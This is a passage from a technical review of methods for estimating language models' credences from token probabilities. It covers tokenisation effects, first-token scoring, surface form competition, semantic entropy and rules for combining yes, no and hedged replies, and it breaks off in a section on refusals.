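Pohl, Cognetta and colleagues (2025), in *Decoding-Free Sampling Strategies for LLM Marginalization*, repeated the measurement on Llama 2 and the newer Gemma 3. They too found most of the probability on the default tokenisation, and much of the rest on tokenisations that differ from it only by splitting one token in two. In 52% to 83% of cases, depending on the model and task, the usual sampling method gave a lower sum than they got by adding up distinct tokenisations, so some earlier estimates may be too low. When they used the probabilities to answer multiple-choice questions,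 the default was nearly always more accurate than the sum of all the others. Using only the others was somewhat more accurate for both Llama 2 models on medical questions and, by one of the two ways of estimating their sum, for a small Gemma 3 model on a set of basic questions.

The default tokenisation can hold nearly all the probability of a short English answer, but its share declines as texts get longer. Vieira and colleagues measured how much of a model's total probability falls on texts that use the default tokenisation throughout, and their results imply a share of only about 38% for Llama 3.1 8B. The share is this low because a single departure from the default excludes a whole text, and the texts that models generate without a prompt can be long. Geh and colleagues saw the same decline with length, and traced most of it to code and to languages other than English.

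Vieira and colleagues treat the remainder as an error, because unusual tokenisations never occur in the training data, and they remove it by rescaling the probabilities of the default tokenisations to add up to 1. Cao and Rimell would count it. An evaluator who wants to know how often a model will reply "David Fincher" should count it too, since the reader sees the same two words whichever tokens the model used.

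### Spaces, capitals and word endings

Many tokenisers attach a space to the start of a word, so " Yes" and "Yes" are different tokens. If a prompt ends with "Answer:", the natural continuation is " Yes". Suppose " Yes" has a probability of 0.70 and "Yes" has 0.02. An evaluator who looks up only "Yes" will wrongly conclude that the model rarely answers yes. Adding up the probabilities of all the variants, including those with different capitalisation, avoids this error. Lovering and colleagues did this for the colours of their marbles.

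When a tokeniser puts spaces at the start of words, a token doesn't show whether the word is finished. Suppose the tokeniser splits "Fincher" into " Finch" and "er". The probability of " Finch" after "David" then includes every reply that continues with "er", so it isn't the probability of the name "David Finch". If " Finch" has a probability of 0.95 and "er" follows it 99% of the time, the complete word "Finch" has a probability of at most 0.95 × 0.01, or about 0.01.

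Pimentel and Meister (2024), in *How to Compute the Probability of a Word*, derive the general correction. The evaluator multiplies the word's token probabilities by the probability that the next token starts a new word or ends the text, and divides by the same probability measured just before the word. They found that many linguistic studies had omitted this correction. When they applied it to two earlier analyses, the measured quantities changed by statistically significant amounts, but the conclusions did not change. *Leading Whitespaces of Language Models' Subword Vocabulary Pose a Confound* (2024) proves that without a correction the probabilities of all possible next words may not add up to 1. The example shows why, since the uncorrected method counts each reply that says "Fincher" under both that name and "Finch".

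### Reading only the first token

Some difficulty remains with multiple-choice questions, even though the answer can be a single letter. Evaluators often compare the probabilities of "A", "B", "C" and "D" as the first token of the reply and record the most probable letter as the model's choice. But a chat model may start with "Sure" or "The answer is" instead. If "Sure" has a probability of 0.90, "A" has 0.06 and "C" has 0.03, the evaluator records "A", even though the 90% of replies that start with "Sure" could all go on to choose C.

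In *My Answer is C*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024) measured how often this happens. They gave six instruction-tuned models questions from MMLU, a large multiple-choice test of knowledge, and told them to reply with a single letter. They then compared the first-token choice with the choice in the full reply.

| Model | Choices that differ | Accuracy by first token | Accuracy by full reply |
|---|---|---|---|
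| Llama 2 7B | 51.4% | 34.9% | 41.0% |
| Llama 2 13B | 35.3% | 40.2% | 47.6% |
| Llama 2 70B | 13.2% | 53.9% | 55.6% |
| Mistral 7B v0.1 | 15.1% | 51.2% | 52.0% |
| Mistral 7B v0.2 | 10.2% | 53.2% | 53.6% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 9.0% | 65.9% | 66.3% |

Refusals explain some of the mismatch. Llama 2 7B refused every question in MMLU's moral scenarios subject, but the first-token method still produced a letter for each one. The two methods disagreed up to 66% of the time for that model on survey questions about public issues, where refusals were more common.

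The prompt can also affect the first token more than the full reply. When Wang and colleagues included a sample question with "Answer: C" to show the format, the first-token method gave C about 85% of the time for Llama 2 70B, while the full replies were spread more evenly over the options. The first-token method gave C 32% of the time when the prompt had no sample question and told the model to start with a letter.

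*Look at the Text* (2024) reports an even larger gap for Gemma 7B, which got 30.2% on MMLU when scored by first token and 50.8% when scored by full reply. All of these models date from 2023 or early 2024, and within the Llama family the larger ones showed less mismatch. Newer models may therefore follow the instruction to give one letter more reliably. An evaluator can easily check by reading some full replies before trusting the first token.

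### Settings and access

Even a correctly computed probability depends on the sampling settings. Besides temperature, users can often set a cutoff that removes unlikely tokens. *Top-k* sampling keeps only the *k* most probable tokens, and *top-p* sampling keeps the smallest set whose total probability exceeds *p*. Suppose the first token of a reply is "David" with probability 0.80, "Quentin" with 0.12 and "Christopher" with 0.08. With *p* = 0.9, the software drops "Christopher" and rescales the other two to sum to 1, which raises "David" to 0.87. With *p* = 0.5, it keeps only "David", whose probability becomes 1.

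Keeling and Street, who favour a temperature of 1, also recommend *p* = 1, which removes nothing. They argue that if a model has credences, these must be somewhere in its trained weights, so a setting that the user picks can't change them. With both values at 1, the software reproduces the distribution that the model learned. That is a good reason to prefer these settings when describing a model's output, but it doesn't show that the output reveals a credence. Keeling and Street say that we still lack a positive reason to think it does. A different temperature can also make the probabilities match accuracy better, as it did for Kadavath and colleagues, but then the evaluator has corrected the model's probabilities.

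Evaluators also have limited access to logprobs. According to *Certain but not Probable?*, in November 2025 OpenAI and DeepSeek returned them for only the 20 most probable tokens at each position. If "David" isn't among the 20, the evaluator learns only that it is no more probable than the last token listed. The providers also returned logprobs only for positions in the reply that the model wrote. If the reply is "David Fincher", an evaluator can see that "Christopher" was a possible first token, but not which surnames would have followed it.

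Models with downloadable weights don't have these limits. An evaluator can run them on any text and read the probability of every token, which is why Pohl and colleagues used only such models. For other models, the fallback is to collect many replies and count how often each answer appears, which is less precise. In 100 replies, an answer with a probability of 0.76 will usually appear between 68 and 84 times, and one with a probability of 0.001 will probably not appear at all.

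### Models that reason before answering

Many models now write out their reasoning before they answer, and that reasoning becomes part of the input for the answer. Suppose a model, asked whether Fincher directed *Fight Club*, writes "so the director was Fincher" and then gives "Yes" a probability of 0.99. That number is the probability of "Yes" given this particular reasoning. On another attempt, the model might confuse the film with a different one and give "Yes" a probability of 0.01.

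To get the probability of "Yes" given only the question, the evaluator has to average over the reasoning that the model might write:

$$P(\text{Yes} \mid q) = \sum_r P(r \mid q) \times P(\text{Yes} \mid q, r)$$

Here *q* is the question and *r* is one possible piece of reasoning. There are far too many possible reasonings to list, but an evaluator can have the model answer several times and average the probabilities it gives the answer. If "Yes" gets 0.99 after seven of ten reasonings and 0.01 after the other three, the average is (7 × 0.99 + 3 × 0.01) / 10, or about 0.70, which is far from the probability in any single attempt.

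The evaluator must average the probabilities, not the logprobs. Averaging the ten logprobs and exponentiating gives 0.25, because the three very low values dominate. With only ten attempts, the standard error of the 0.70 is about 0.14, and it takes around 100 attempts to bring it below 0.05.

When the reasoning settles the answer this firmly, token probabilities add almost nothing to a count of the replies, since seven replies of "Yes" out of ten also give 0.70. Counting also works if the provider doesn't expose logprobs. Repeated attempts are also needed when a model reasons and then states a probability such as "90%", because that number can vary between attempts.

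The average, 0.70, is the probability that the model will end up at "Yes", estimated before it starts to reason, while the individual reading of 0.99 measures how firmly one line of reasoning led it there. A person working through a problem can also start out unsure and finish nearly certain, so an evaluator who reports a single credence for a reasoning model should say whether it applies before or after the reasoning.

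## Adding up different wordings of the same answer

Suppose an evaluator asks "What did Anna watch Fight Club on?" and a model gives "television" a probability of 0.30, "computer" 0.25, "PC" 0.20 and "phone" 0.25. (These numbers are illustrative, as are those below about Anna, film directors and birth dates.) The most probable string is "television", but "computer" and "PC" mean the same thing here, so 45% of the model's replies will say that Anna used a computer and 30% that she used a television. An evaluator who compares single strings will therefore misidentify the model's most probable answer.

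*Surface Form Competition* (Holtzman, West and colleagues, 2021) gave its name to this problem, in which synonyms compete for the same probability. In one example, a multiple-choice question asks what a person should use to submerge himself in water. The only sensible option is "Whirlpool bath", but a model will put much of its probability on "Bathtub", which isn't an option, so the rare phrase "Whirlpool bath" may get less probability than "Puddle". In another example, GPT-3 ranked "USA" above "Canada" as the most populous nation in North America, but ranked "Canada" first when the other option was "U.S. of A."

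The direct remedy is to add up the probabilities of every string *s* in a *meaning class* *c*, the set of all answers that say the same thing in reply to the question *q*:

$$P(c \mid q) = \sum_{s \in c} P(s \mid q)$$

The strings must be complete replies, or the sum would count some of them twice. A bigger problem is that nobody can list every wording. Researchers have tried to correct the probability of a single wording, to limit how much the missing wordings could matter, and to estimate the whole sum from a sample.

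### Dividing by the prior probability

Holtzman and colleagues' correction divides an answer's probability by its *prior* probability, which is how likely the model is to write the same string without the question:

$$\text{score}(y) = \frac{P(y \mid \text{question})}{P(y \mid \text{neutral prompt})}$$

The neutral prompt is a short text that suits the task, such as "? the answer is:". A rare phrase has a low prior, so dividing by the prior raises its score more than a common phrase's. If the priors of "television", "computer" and "PC" are 0.10, 0.05 and 0.02, their scores are 3, 5 and 10, so both names for a computer now score higher than "television".

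Holtzman and colleagues tested the correction on 16 sets of multiple-choice questions with eight sizes of GPT-2 and GPT-3. For every size, it gave the best or joint best accuracy on more than 60% of the sets. Results for the largest GPT-3 show how much the benefit varied:

| Test | Highest string probability | Highest average logprob | Highest corrected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenBookQA (science) | 33.2% | 43.8% | 58.0% |
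| CommonsenseQA | 61.0% | 57.4% | 66.7% |
| COPA (causes and effects) | 85.2% | 82.8% | 89.2% |
| ARC Easy (school science) | 73.5% | 67.0% | 63.3% |
| HellaSwag (text endings) | 57.6% | 77.2% | 53.5% |

The correction may have done worse on ARC Easy and HellaSwag because it removes a useful clue, the answer's prior probability. Many correct answers in ARC Easy are stock phrases, and many wrong endings in HellaSwag are odd regardless of context.

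Holtzman and colleagues also tried to show that the correction had worked by removing competition between wordings. A COPA question might ask whether the bar closed because "it was crowded" or because "it was 3 AM". They reversed such questions, so that the model read "It was crowded so" or "It was 3 AM so", and they scored the same string, "the bar closed", each time. With only one string to score, wordings can't compete. They concluded that competition was the main cause of the original problem, but their results support this only weakly. String probability did better on the reversed questions than on the originals for four of the eight model sizes. For the largest GPT-3 it did worse, at 83.6% against 85.2%. Holtzman and colleagues suggest that the reversed sentences are less natural, which may explain part of this.

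Even where the correction picks the right answer, its output can't serve as a credence. Scores of 3, 5 and 10 are not probabilities. *Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy* (Wiegreffe, Finlayson and colleagues, 2023) points out that converting such scores into probabilities would require the scores of all possible strings, including very rare ones for which models' probabilities are unreliable. Evaluators can instead rescale only the listed options' scores so that they add up to 1. *How to Evaluate When You Don't Know How to Evaluate?* (2026) defines a measure of this kind, and still includes the correction among its scoring methods for base models. With "television" and "computer" as the options, the measure would give 3/8 and 5/8, but these shares don't match how often the model gives either answer.

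The division also removes more than the effects of wording. Suppose a model is asked who directed an obscure film and gives "Steven Spielberg" 0.30 and "David Fincher" 0.10, with priors of 0.03 and 0.005. Dividing each probability by its prior gives Spielberg 10 and Fincher 20, so Fincher ranks first, although the model names Spielberg three times as often. Spielberg's prior may be high because he directed many films, which is a good reason to guess his name. Wiegreffe and colleagues observe that the correction penalises any answer that the model treats as the answer to many questions.

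### How much can the missing wordings matter?

Wiegreffe and colleagues also proposed a direct measure of competition. For each listed option, they subtract the option's probability from the probability of its whole meaning class, and add up the differences. If the options for Anna's question are "television" and "computer", the result is 0.20, the probability of "PC".

An evaluator who doesn't know all the synonyms can't calculate this amount, but can put a limit on it. The *expressed mass* is the share of the model's probability that falls on the answers the evaluator counts, in this case the listed options. Competition can't exceed the remainder. And if the remainder is smaller than the gap between the two most probable options, no set of synonyms can change which one wins:

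$$1 - \text{expressed mass} < P(\text{top option}) - P(\text{second option})$$

In Wiegreffe and colleagues' example, "whirlpool bath" has a probability of 0.55 and "puddle" has 0.35, which leaves 0.10. Even if all of that remainder belonged to synonyms of "puddle", that meaning would reach only 0.45. For Anna's question, the remainder is 0.45 and the gap between the top two answers is 0.05, so synonyms could change which meaning is most probable. Failing the test doesn't prove that the top answer is wrong, however, since the remainder might consist entirely of other answers, such as "phone".

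Putting the options in the prompt raises the expressed mass. When the prompt also included two worked examples, competition could have changed at most 5% of the instruction-tuned models' predictions on each of three tests. But a higher expressed mass didn't always bring higher accuracy. Across prompts for MMLU, the multiple-choice knowledge test, the rank correlation between the two was 1.00 for FLAN-T5 and 0.98 for one of the later GPT-3 models, but −0.84 for both OPT 30B and a small GPT-3, which are base models. The prior correction tended to reduce accuracy for the strongest models, which did best when the prompt included the options.

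Another of their experiments suggests why the two measures can diverge. When the models saw MMLU's answer options without the question, the expressed mass rose from about 0% to 67% on average. Adding the question raised expressed mass by only about 3 points, but accuracy by about 12. The options show a model which strings to use, but which one is right depends on the question. High expressed mass therefore makes it less likely that synonyms have distorted a comparison, but it is weak evidence that the model favours the right option.

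Those six models all date from 2022 or earlier, but newer models are also sensitive to wording. In *Are We Evaluating Knowledge or Phrasing?*, Janeiro, Videau and colleagues (2026) trained one model on English text and another on a Spanish translation of the same text. On ARC Easy, the English model led by 5.3 points when answers were scored by string probability, and the prior correction reduced that gap only to 4.4. When the models wrote their own answers, they scored 33.1% and 33.2%. The gap therefore seems to come mostly from how well the wording of the options suited each model. They also found large effects of wording in models with 70 and 120 billion parameters.

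Janeiro and colleagues have another model write five paraphrases of each option, then score the option by its most probable wording. This is a sensible way to test whether a model has learned a fact in at least one form. But it doesn't give the probability of a meaning, and for Anna's question it would still rank "television", at 0.30, above "computer", at 0.25. They object that a sum or average would measure whether the model gives high probability to *all* the phrasings. That is a fair objection to averaging logprobs, where one improbable wording can lower the result a lot. It doesn't apply to summing probabilities, because a sum is never lower than its largest term, so a model that always uses the same wording doesn't get a lower score.

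### Sampling answers and grouping them

Open questions have no list of options, so the evaluator has to find the wordings by letting the model answer. Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2023), in *Semantic Uncertainty*, sampled about ten answers to each question, grouped those with the same meaning, and added up the string probabilities in each group. They then calculated the *semantic entropy*, which measures how widely the probability is spread over meanings:

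$$SE = -\sum_c P(c \mid q) \log P(c \mid q)$$

"Semantic Uncertainty" gives the example of a model that is asked for the capital of France and assigns a probability of 0.5 to "Paris", 0.4 to "It's Paris" and 0.1 to "London". Treated as three separate answers, these have an entropy of 0.94. Grouping the first two gives Paris 0.9 and London 0.1, which lowers the entropy to 0.33. The grouped entropy would be 0 if every answer had the same meaning.

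The grouping relies on *entailment*. One sentence entails another if the second must be true whenever the first is. Two answers count as equivalent if each entails the other, and a smaller language model trained to recognise entailment tests for this. Its input includes the question along with each answer, because "Paris" alone isn't a claim. The algorithm compares each answer in turn with the first member of every existing group. The answer joins a group if each entails the other, and starts a new group if it matches none.

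Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, tested the method on 30 combinations of models and tasks, including trivia, biology and arithmetic. They used AUROC to measure how well it separated right answers from wrong ones. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer gets a lower uncertainty score than a randomly chosen wrong one, so guessing scores 0.5 and perfect separation scores 1. Semantic entropy averaged 0.790, compared with 0.691 for entropy without grouping and 0.698 for Kadavath and colleagues' true-or-false method. This is good evidence that variation in meaning reveals errors better than variation in wording does. Semantic entropy can't reveal errors that a model makes consistently, since a model that always names the same wrong director has a semantic entropy of 0.

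Entropy also differs from a credence. It is the same whether a model gives Fincher 0.9 and Tarantino 0.1 or the reverse. To get a number for the claim about Fincher, the evaluator needs the probability of the group of answers that mean Fincher. *SePer* (2025) uses meaning groups this way to estimate how strongly a model favours a given reference answer.

We can estimate the total probability of every wording of the correct answer by sampling answers and counting how many give it. Kuhn and colleagues considered finding this total intractable, which is true if it means listing every wording. Farquhar and colleagues offer a version of their method that uses only the share of sampled answers in each group with the same meaning, and it detected errors about as well as the version that uses string probabilities. The counting version is a better basis for a credence, because the other version averages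 logprobs over an answer's length, and the results are no longer probabilities.

Counting has its own cost in precision. If 35 of 50 replies name Fincher, the estimate is 0.70, and its standard error is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.7 \times 0.3}{50}} \approx 0.065$$

The true probability could easily be 0.60 or 0.80, and halving the error would take 200 samples. Both studies typically used only ten samples, which makes the error more than twice as large. *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* (2025) addresses the related problem of estimating the number of classes when the sample may have missed some.

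Kuhn and colleagues detected errors best at a sampling temperature of 0.5, and Farquhar and colleagues removed unlikely tokens before sampling. Both choices also change how often each answer appears, so they suit error detection better than estimating the model's own probability for a class. A separate test would have to check whether the resulting probabilities match how often the answers are right.

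### Newer ways to compare meanings

Some later methods replace separate groups with degrees of similarity. *Dissecting Training-Free Uncertainty Estimation in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) describes Kernel Language Entropy, which links each pair of answers with a weight that depends on whether entailment holds in both directions, one or neither. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) describes Semantic Density, which gives an answer a low uncertainty score when many probable samples are close to it in meaning. Both methods keep information that strict grouping discards. But both produce an uncertainty score, so an evaluator who wants a credence in a particular claim still has to decide which answers count towards it.

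Hoche, Guimard and Franchi (2026), in *Semantic Uncertainty Quantification Needs Factual Equivalence*, argue that the procedure's main weakness is the test for whether two answers match, and that researchers have refined the wrong part. Entailment models gave an average similarity of only 0.29 to pairs of correct answers that differed greatly in length, such as "It is Paris." and "The capital city of France is indeed Paris." Sentence encoders, which turn each text into a list of numbers and compare the lists, gave an average similarity of 0.91 to pairs that contradicted each other on the key fact but were otherwise worded alike.

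Hoche and colleagues trained a new encoder that reads the question with each answer. They sampled answers from Llama 3.1 8B, had another model mark them right or wrong, and trained the encoder to place right answers close together and keep them apart from wrong ones. Using this encoder in existing methods improved results in 120 of 126 comparisons, and the best version reached an average AUROC of 0.76, against 0.68 for the strongest existing method. Raveendran and Baskarakurukkal (2026) are more optimistic about ordinary encoders. In *Embedding Semantic Entropy*, they report that grouping answers by the distance between their encodings performs almost as well as grouping them by entailment.

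### Rescaling a token's probability

Richardson, Anderson and colleagues (2026), in *From Token Probabilities to Semantic Constraints*, take a different approach in a framework called ModelLog. A token may have a low probability only because many other continuations are also acceptable. ModelLog therefore multiplies the token's odds by the effective number of plausible alternatives:

$$\frac{\hat p}{1 - \hat p} = e^{H} \times \frac{p}{1 - p}$$

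Here *p* is the token probability, $\hat p$ is the rescaled value, and *H* is the entropy of the most probable tokens, for example those that together account for 95% of the probability. If 50 tokens are equally probable, $e^H$ is 50.

In one example, a small model gives "airplane" a probability of 0.0055 after "A computer is not an", where there are about 53 effective alternatives. The formula raises this to about 0.23. (The paper prints 0.58, which doesn't follow from its formula.) After "A computer is an", the probability is 0.00003, and the formula raises it to about 0.002. The rescaled numbers make it clearer that "airplane" is a reasonable continuation of the first sentence but not the second.

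The result estimates whether a token is an *acceptable* continuation, and several tokens can be acceptable at once. For Anna's question, the effective number of alternatives is about 4, and the rescaled values are 0.63 for "television", 0.57 for "computer", 0.57 for "phone" and 0.50 for "PC", which add up to 2.27. "Television" is still first, because multiplying all the odds by the same number doesn't change their order. ModelLog therefore doesn't solve the problem of synonyms. It also currently handles only single tokens, which excludes most names.

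Richardson and colleagues use the rescaled values to test whether a model's predictions are logically consistent. For example, if "dog" is an acceptable end to "A golden retriever is a", then "mammal" should be too. They measured how often a model's values made such a rule more likely to hold than it would be if each prediction had a 50% chance of being true. For Google's Gemma 3 models, the rate fell from 80% with 270 million parameters to 45% with 12 billion. The larger models tended to give the more specific word a higher value than the general one.

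This may partly reflect how people write. A writer who knows that golden retrievers are mammals will still usually call one a dog, so a better text predictor should give "dog" a higher probability than "mammal". Any probability given to "dog" is unavailable to "mammal", even though both words are correct.

### Answers that overlap

Grouping replies by meaning counts "computer" and "PC" as the same answer, but it still puts each reply in exactly one class and treats any two classes as rival answers. This can fail when one answer is a more specific version of another. Suppose a model answers "When was Mark Bils born?" ten times, with four replies of "1958", three of "March 1958" and three of "April 1958". "March 1958" entails "1958", but not the reverse, so a test that requires entailment in both directions puts them in different classes. The three classes get 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3, which makes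 the model look very unsure, although all ten replies agree on the year.

Farquhar and colleagues asked a model when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service. It sometimes generated "1998" and sometimes "1 October 1998". Their method treated these as different answers and wrongly flagged the reply as a probable error.

A looser test can fail in the opposite way. For short factual claims, Farquhar and colleagues counted two answers as equivalent if at least one entailed the other and neither contradicted the other. By that rule, "1958" matches both "March 1958" and "April 1958", which don't match each other, so the groups depend on the order of the replies. If "1958" comes first, all ten replies join its group. If "March 1958" comes first and "April 1958" second, they start separate groups, and the four "1958" replies could join either. Kuhn and colleagues acknowledge that their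 groups might also depend on the order of comparison, though they noticed no problem in practice.

An evaluator who cares about one proposition can avoid this by checking only whether each reply entails that proposition. All ten replies entail that Bils was born in 1958, so that claim gets 1.0. Three entail that he was born in March 1958, three contradict it, and four leave the month open, so the March claim could get any number from 0.3 to 0.7. Only a more specific question can narrow that range.

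Whether two answers are equivalent also depends on the question. "1958" and "March 1958" are the same answer to "In which year was he born?" but not to "In which month?" *Credal Large Language Models for Semantic Commitment under Uncertainty* (2026) accounts for this by asking a model whether two replies "give the same answer to the question". The judgement can still depend on factual knowledge. "The director of Seven" and "David Fincher" pick out the same man, but a model could write one without connecting it to the other. If the model that groups the answers makes the connection, the group's combined probability reflects the knowledge of both models. This is a practical version of Chalmers's puzzle about Wanda Tinasky.

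Long replies are harder to group because one paragraph can make many claims. For biographies, Farquhar and colleagues had a model split each text into separate claims and write questions that each claim would answer. They then grouped new answers to those questions. Short replies such as "Yes" and "He did" are easier to group, although hedges and refusals need separate rules.

### Mistakes in the grouping

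Even when the right classes are clear, the model that sorts the replies makes mistakes. Kuhn and colleagues checked 300 of its judgements on each of two sets of questions and found that about 93% were right in one set and 95% in the other. At a temperature of 1.5, where many answers were nonsensical, accuracy fell to 61%. *Anchor and Check* (2026) audited 200 pairs of answers that an entailment model had merged and found that 8% were clearly wrong.

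These errors directly change the estimated credence. If 35 of 50 replies name Fincher but the sorting model puts five of them in a separate group because they are unusually long, the estimate falls from 0.70 to 0.60. Wrongly merging other answers into the Fincher group would raise it. More samples reduce the sampling error, but they don't correct a mistake the sorting model makes each time.

More sophisticated grouping doesn't always work better. *Anchor and Check* compared grouping short answers with a small entailment model to grouping them only if they matched exactly after minor formatting differences were removed. On two sets of trivia and search questions, the entailment model gave every method based on agreement between answers a lower AUROC than exact matching did, by 1.1 to 2.6 points. For short names and dates, an evaluator may do better with exact matching and a list of known variants,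 and can check a sample of the groups by hand before relying on the totals.

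## Turning yes, no, hedges and refusals into one number

Replies to a yes-or-no question are easy to sort by meaning, but an evaluator still has to decide which ones count towards the credence and how to combine them. Suppose a model answers "Did Fincher direct Fight Club?" with the probabilities below, and every reply is a single token. (The numbers are illustrative, as are all those below that don't come from a named study.)

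| Kind of reply | Replies | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Affirmation | "Yes" 0.50, "yes" 0.08, "Sure" 0.02 | 0.60 |
| Denial | "No" 0.15, "no" 0.05 | 0.20 |
| Hedge | "Probably" 0.12, "Unsure" 0.05 | 0.17 |
| Anything else | | 0.03 |

Plausible rules turn this one distribution into credences as low as 0.50 and as high as 0.78.

### Three bridge principles

Keeling and Street consider three bridge principles and reject all of them. Let $s_X$ be a prompt that asks the model to affirm or deny a proposition *X*. The *simple* principle equates the model's credence in *X* with the probability of "Yes":

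$$cr(X) = p(\text{Yes} \mid s_X)$$

This gives 0.50. Keeling and Street object that it arbitrarily ignores "yes" and "Sure".

The *additive* principle sums over $C_{\text{Yes}}$, the meaning class of "Yes":

$$cr(X) = \sum_{t \in C_{\text{Yes}}} p(t \mid s_X)$$

This gives 0.60. But models also give some probability to tokens that neither affirm nor deny anything, such as "triangle" and "Basingstoke", so the probabilities of the affirmations and denials add up to less than 1, in this case 0.80.

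The *normalised* principle removes the shortfall by dividing by the total for affirmations and denials:

$$cr(X) = \frac{\sum_{t \in C_{\text{Yes}}} p(t \mid s_X)}{\sum_{t \in C_{\text{Yes}}} p(t \mid s_X) + \sum_{t \in C_{\text{No}}} p(t \mid s_X)}$$

This gives 0.60/0.80 = 0.75. The rationale is that "triangle" expresses no attitude to the claim about Fincher, so its probability is not evidence of what the model believes. Keeling and Street reply that "probably", "perhaps", "unlikely" and "unsure" do express attitudes to the claim. If "Yes" counts because of what it means, "Probably" should count too.

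That objection defeats the normalised principle as an exact rule, but the error may be small. In the example, hedges have a total probability of 0.17. Counting every hedge as a full yes gives 0.77/0.97, or 0.79, and counting every hedge as a no gives 0.62. If a model hedged only 1% of the time, the two results would differ by about 0.01.

### The Minimal Assent Connection

Hofweber and colleagues go through almost the same three steps and accept the last one. In the August 2024 version of their paper, they say that a model asked "Is it the case that *p*?" *minimally assents* to *p* if it gives "yes" a high enough probability as the next token. They call this link between a token and a belief the Minimal Assent Connection.

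Hofweber and colleagues then add up the probabilities of all *assent sequences*, including "yeah", "indeed" and "I couldn't agree more", to get *as*(*p*), and those of all *dissent sequences*, such as "no" and "never", to get *ds*(*p*). The assent total alone is too low for their purpose, since a model may avoid the question by replying that an AI can't address such issues. They define the credence as the share of assent among the replies that either assent or dissent:

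$$cr(p) = \frac{as(p)}{as(p) + ds(p)}$$

Apart from allowing replies of several tokens, this is the normalised principle, and it again gives 0.75.

Their main reason for accepting it is that a model more confident in *p* should, other things being equal, be more likely to say yes. That supports using the ratio to rank claims by how strongly a model believes them, but it gives no reason to prefer the ratio's value of 0.75 to a value on another scale. For example, squaring both totals before dividing would give 0.36/(0.36 + 0.04) = 0.90, which also rises whenever assent becomes more likely relative to dissent.

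The lists of sequences also need care. "No doubt about it" starts with "No" but expresses assent, so an evaluator who reads only the first token will count it as dissent. Hofweber and colleagues doubt that there are plausible cases where the same reply counts as assent for one claim but not for another, and add that an evaluator could make separate lists for each claim. Negative questions look like a plausible case. Asked "Is it the case that Fincher didn't direct Fight Club?", a model that replies "No" may mean "No, he didn't" or "No, that's wrong".

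For practical work, they suggest a *Yes-No approximation*, which counts only "yes" and "no". With the capitalised tokens in the example, it gives 0.50/0.65, or 0.77, close to the full formula's 0.75. They note that the error will depend on the model. It would be larger for a model that varied the wording of its affirmations more than that of its denials. If "Yes" had a probability of 0.30, "He did" 0.30 and "No" 0.20, the full formula would still give 0.75, but the approximation would give 0.60.

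### Hedged answers

One way to include hedges is to give each reply a weight between 0 and 1. Affirmations get 1, denials get 0, and irrelevant replies stay out of the calculation:

$$cr(X) = \frac{\sum_i w_i \, p_i}{\sum_i p_i}$$

If "Probably" counts as a full "Yes", the result is 0.72/0.92, or 0.78. If it has a weight of 0.7, the result is (0.60 + 0.7 × 0.12)/0.92, or 0.74. The second number is slightly lower than the 0.75 that comes from ignoring "Probably", because a hedge pulls the average towards its own weight. Adding "Unsure" with a weight of 0.5 lowers the result to 0.73. But "Unsure" might mean that the model has no view, in which case there would be no reason to give it 0.5 or any other weight.

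Keeling and Street doubt that any rule of this kind can work, because it mixes two scales, the probability of a reply and the degree of confidence that the reply expresses. They see no obvious way to combine a 70% probability of "Yes" with a 12% probability of "probably".

Suppose one model always replies "Probably", and another replies "Yes" 70% of the time and "No" 30% of the time. The weighted formula gives both a credence of 0.7, but the first model always expresses moderate confidence, while the second always answers without hedging and often contradicts itself. The formula gets the first 0.7 from what "Probably" means and the second from how often the model says "Yes". If a model gives both kinds of reply, the formula has to combine these two scales, and it would take a separate argument to show that 0.7 on one equals 0.7 on the other.

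The weight is also hard to choose. Earlier work had compared models' use of hedges with people's, but Liu and Cohan (2026), in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, tested whether a model at least uses each hedge consistently by its own standards. They told 13 models to answer questions from 11 datasets briefly and, when uncertain, to use at most one hedge per sentence. To measure the confidence behind a sentence, they sampled more replies to the same question and had another model check which of them contradicted it. If a model wrote "I think Fincher directed it" and two of ten new replies contradicted this, the confidence would be 0.8. They averaged these scores over every sentence with "I think" to get the model's typical confidence for that phrase on each dataset.

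These averages transferred poorly between datasets. When Liu and Cohan used a hedge's average to predict the confidence behind new sentences from the same dataset, the predictions were off by 0.08 to 0.16 on average, depending on the model. When the sentences came from a different dataset, the average error was 0.12 to 0.29. GPT-5's error rose from 0.11 to 0.26. The confidence behind a phrase tended to be higher on datasets where the model was more accurate, so "probably" may indicate more confidence on an easy dataset than on a hard one.

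Most models ranked their hedges in a fairly similar order across datasets, partly because Liu and Cohan included unhedged sentences in the ranking. Without those sentences, the average rank correlation for Qwen3-32B fell from 0.88 to 0.27. Liu and Cohan's measure also seems to count a new reply that avoids the question in favour of the original sentence, because the reply doesn't contradict it. Still, the results give little support to using a single weight, such as 0.7, for every task.

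An error of 0.2 in the weight of "Probably" would change the result for the Fincher question by only about 0.03, because the word has little probability there. The weight matters more for a model that usually hedges. If 100 attempts produce "Yes" 30 times, "No" twice and "Probably" 68 times, a weight of 0.5 gives 0.64 and a weight of 0.9 gives 0.91.

Hofweber and colleagues avoid the choice by leaving hedged replies out of both lists. They acknowledge that "I am sure that *p*" is a way of assenting to *p*. But they want to check whether a model says this only when its credence in *p* is high, as it should, and the check would be partly circular if hedged replies helped determine that credence. They suggest reading "I am quite sure that *p*" as "*p*, and I am quite sure of it", where only the first half is assent.

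This is a good reason to keep a version of the number without hedges, for instance when testing whether a model's hedges are honest. But the suggested reading doesn't work for weak hedges such as "probably". Someone who answers "probably" hasn't said yes, so the answer can't mean "yes, and probably".

Leaving hedges out can also exaggerate confidence. For the model that said "Probably" 68 times, the formula uses only the other 32 replies and gives 30/32, or 0.94. If the ideal answerer that Wagner and Abend describe had a credence of 0.75 and could reply in any words, it might say "Probably" every time. Then *as*(*p*) and *ds*(*p*) would both be 0 and the formula would give no number. In a real model, the result would depend on the small probabilities that remained for "Yes" and "No".

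### Refusals

Dividing by the sum of the assent and dissent totals also hides how often the model answered. Suppose a model refuses a question 95% of the time, says yes 3% of the time and says no 2% of the time. The formula gives 0.03/0.05, or 0.60, the same as for a model that says yes 60% of the time and no 40% of the time.

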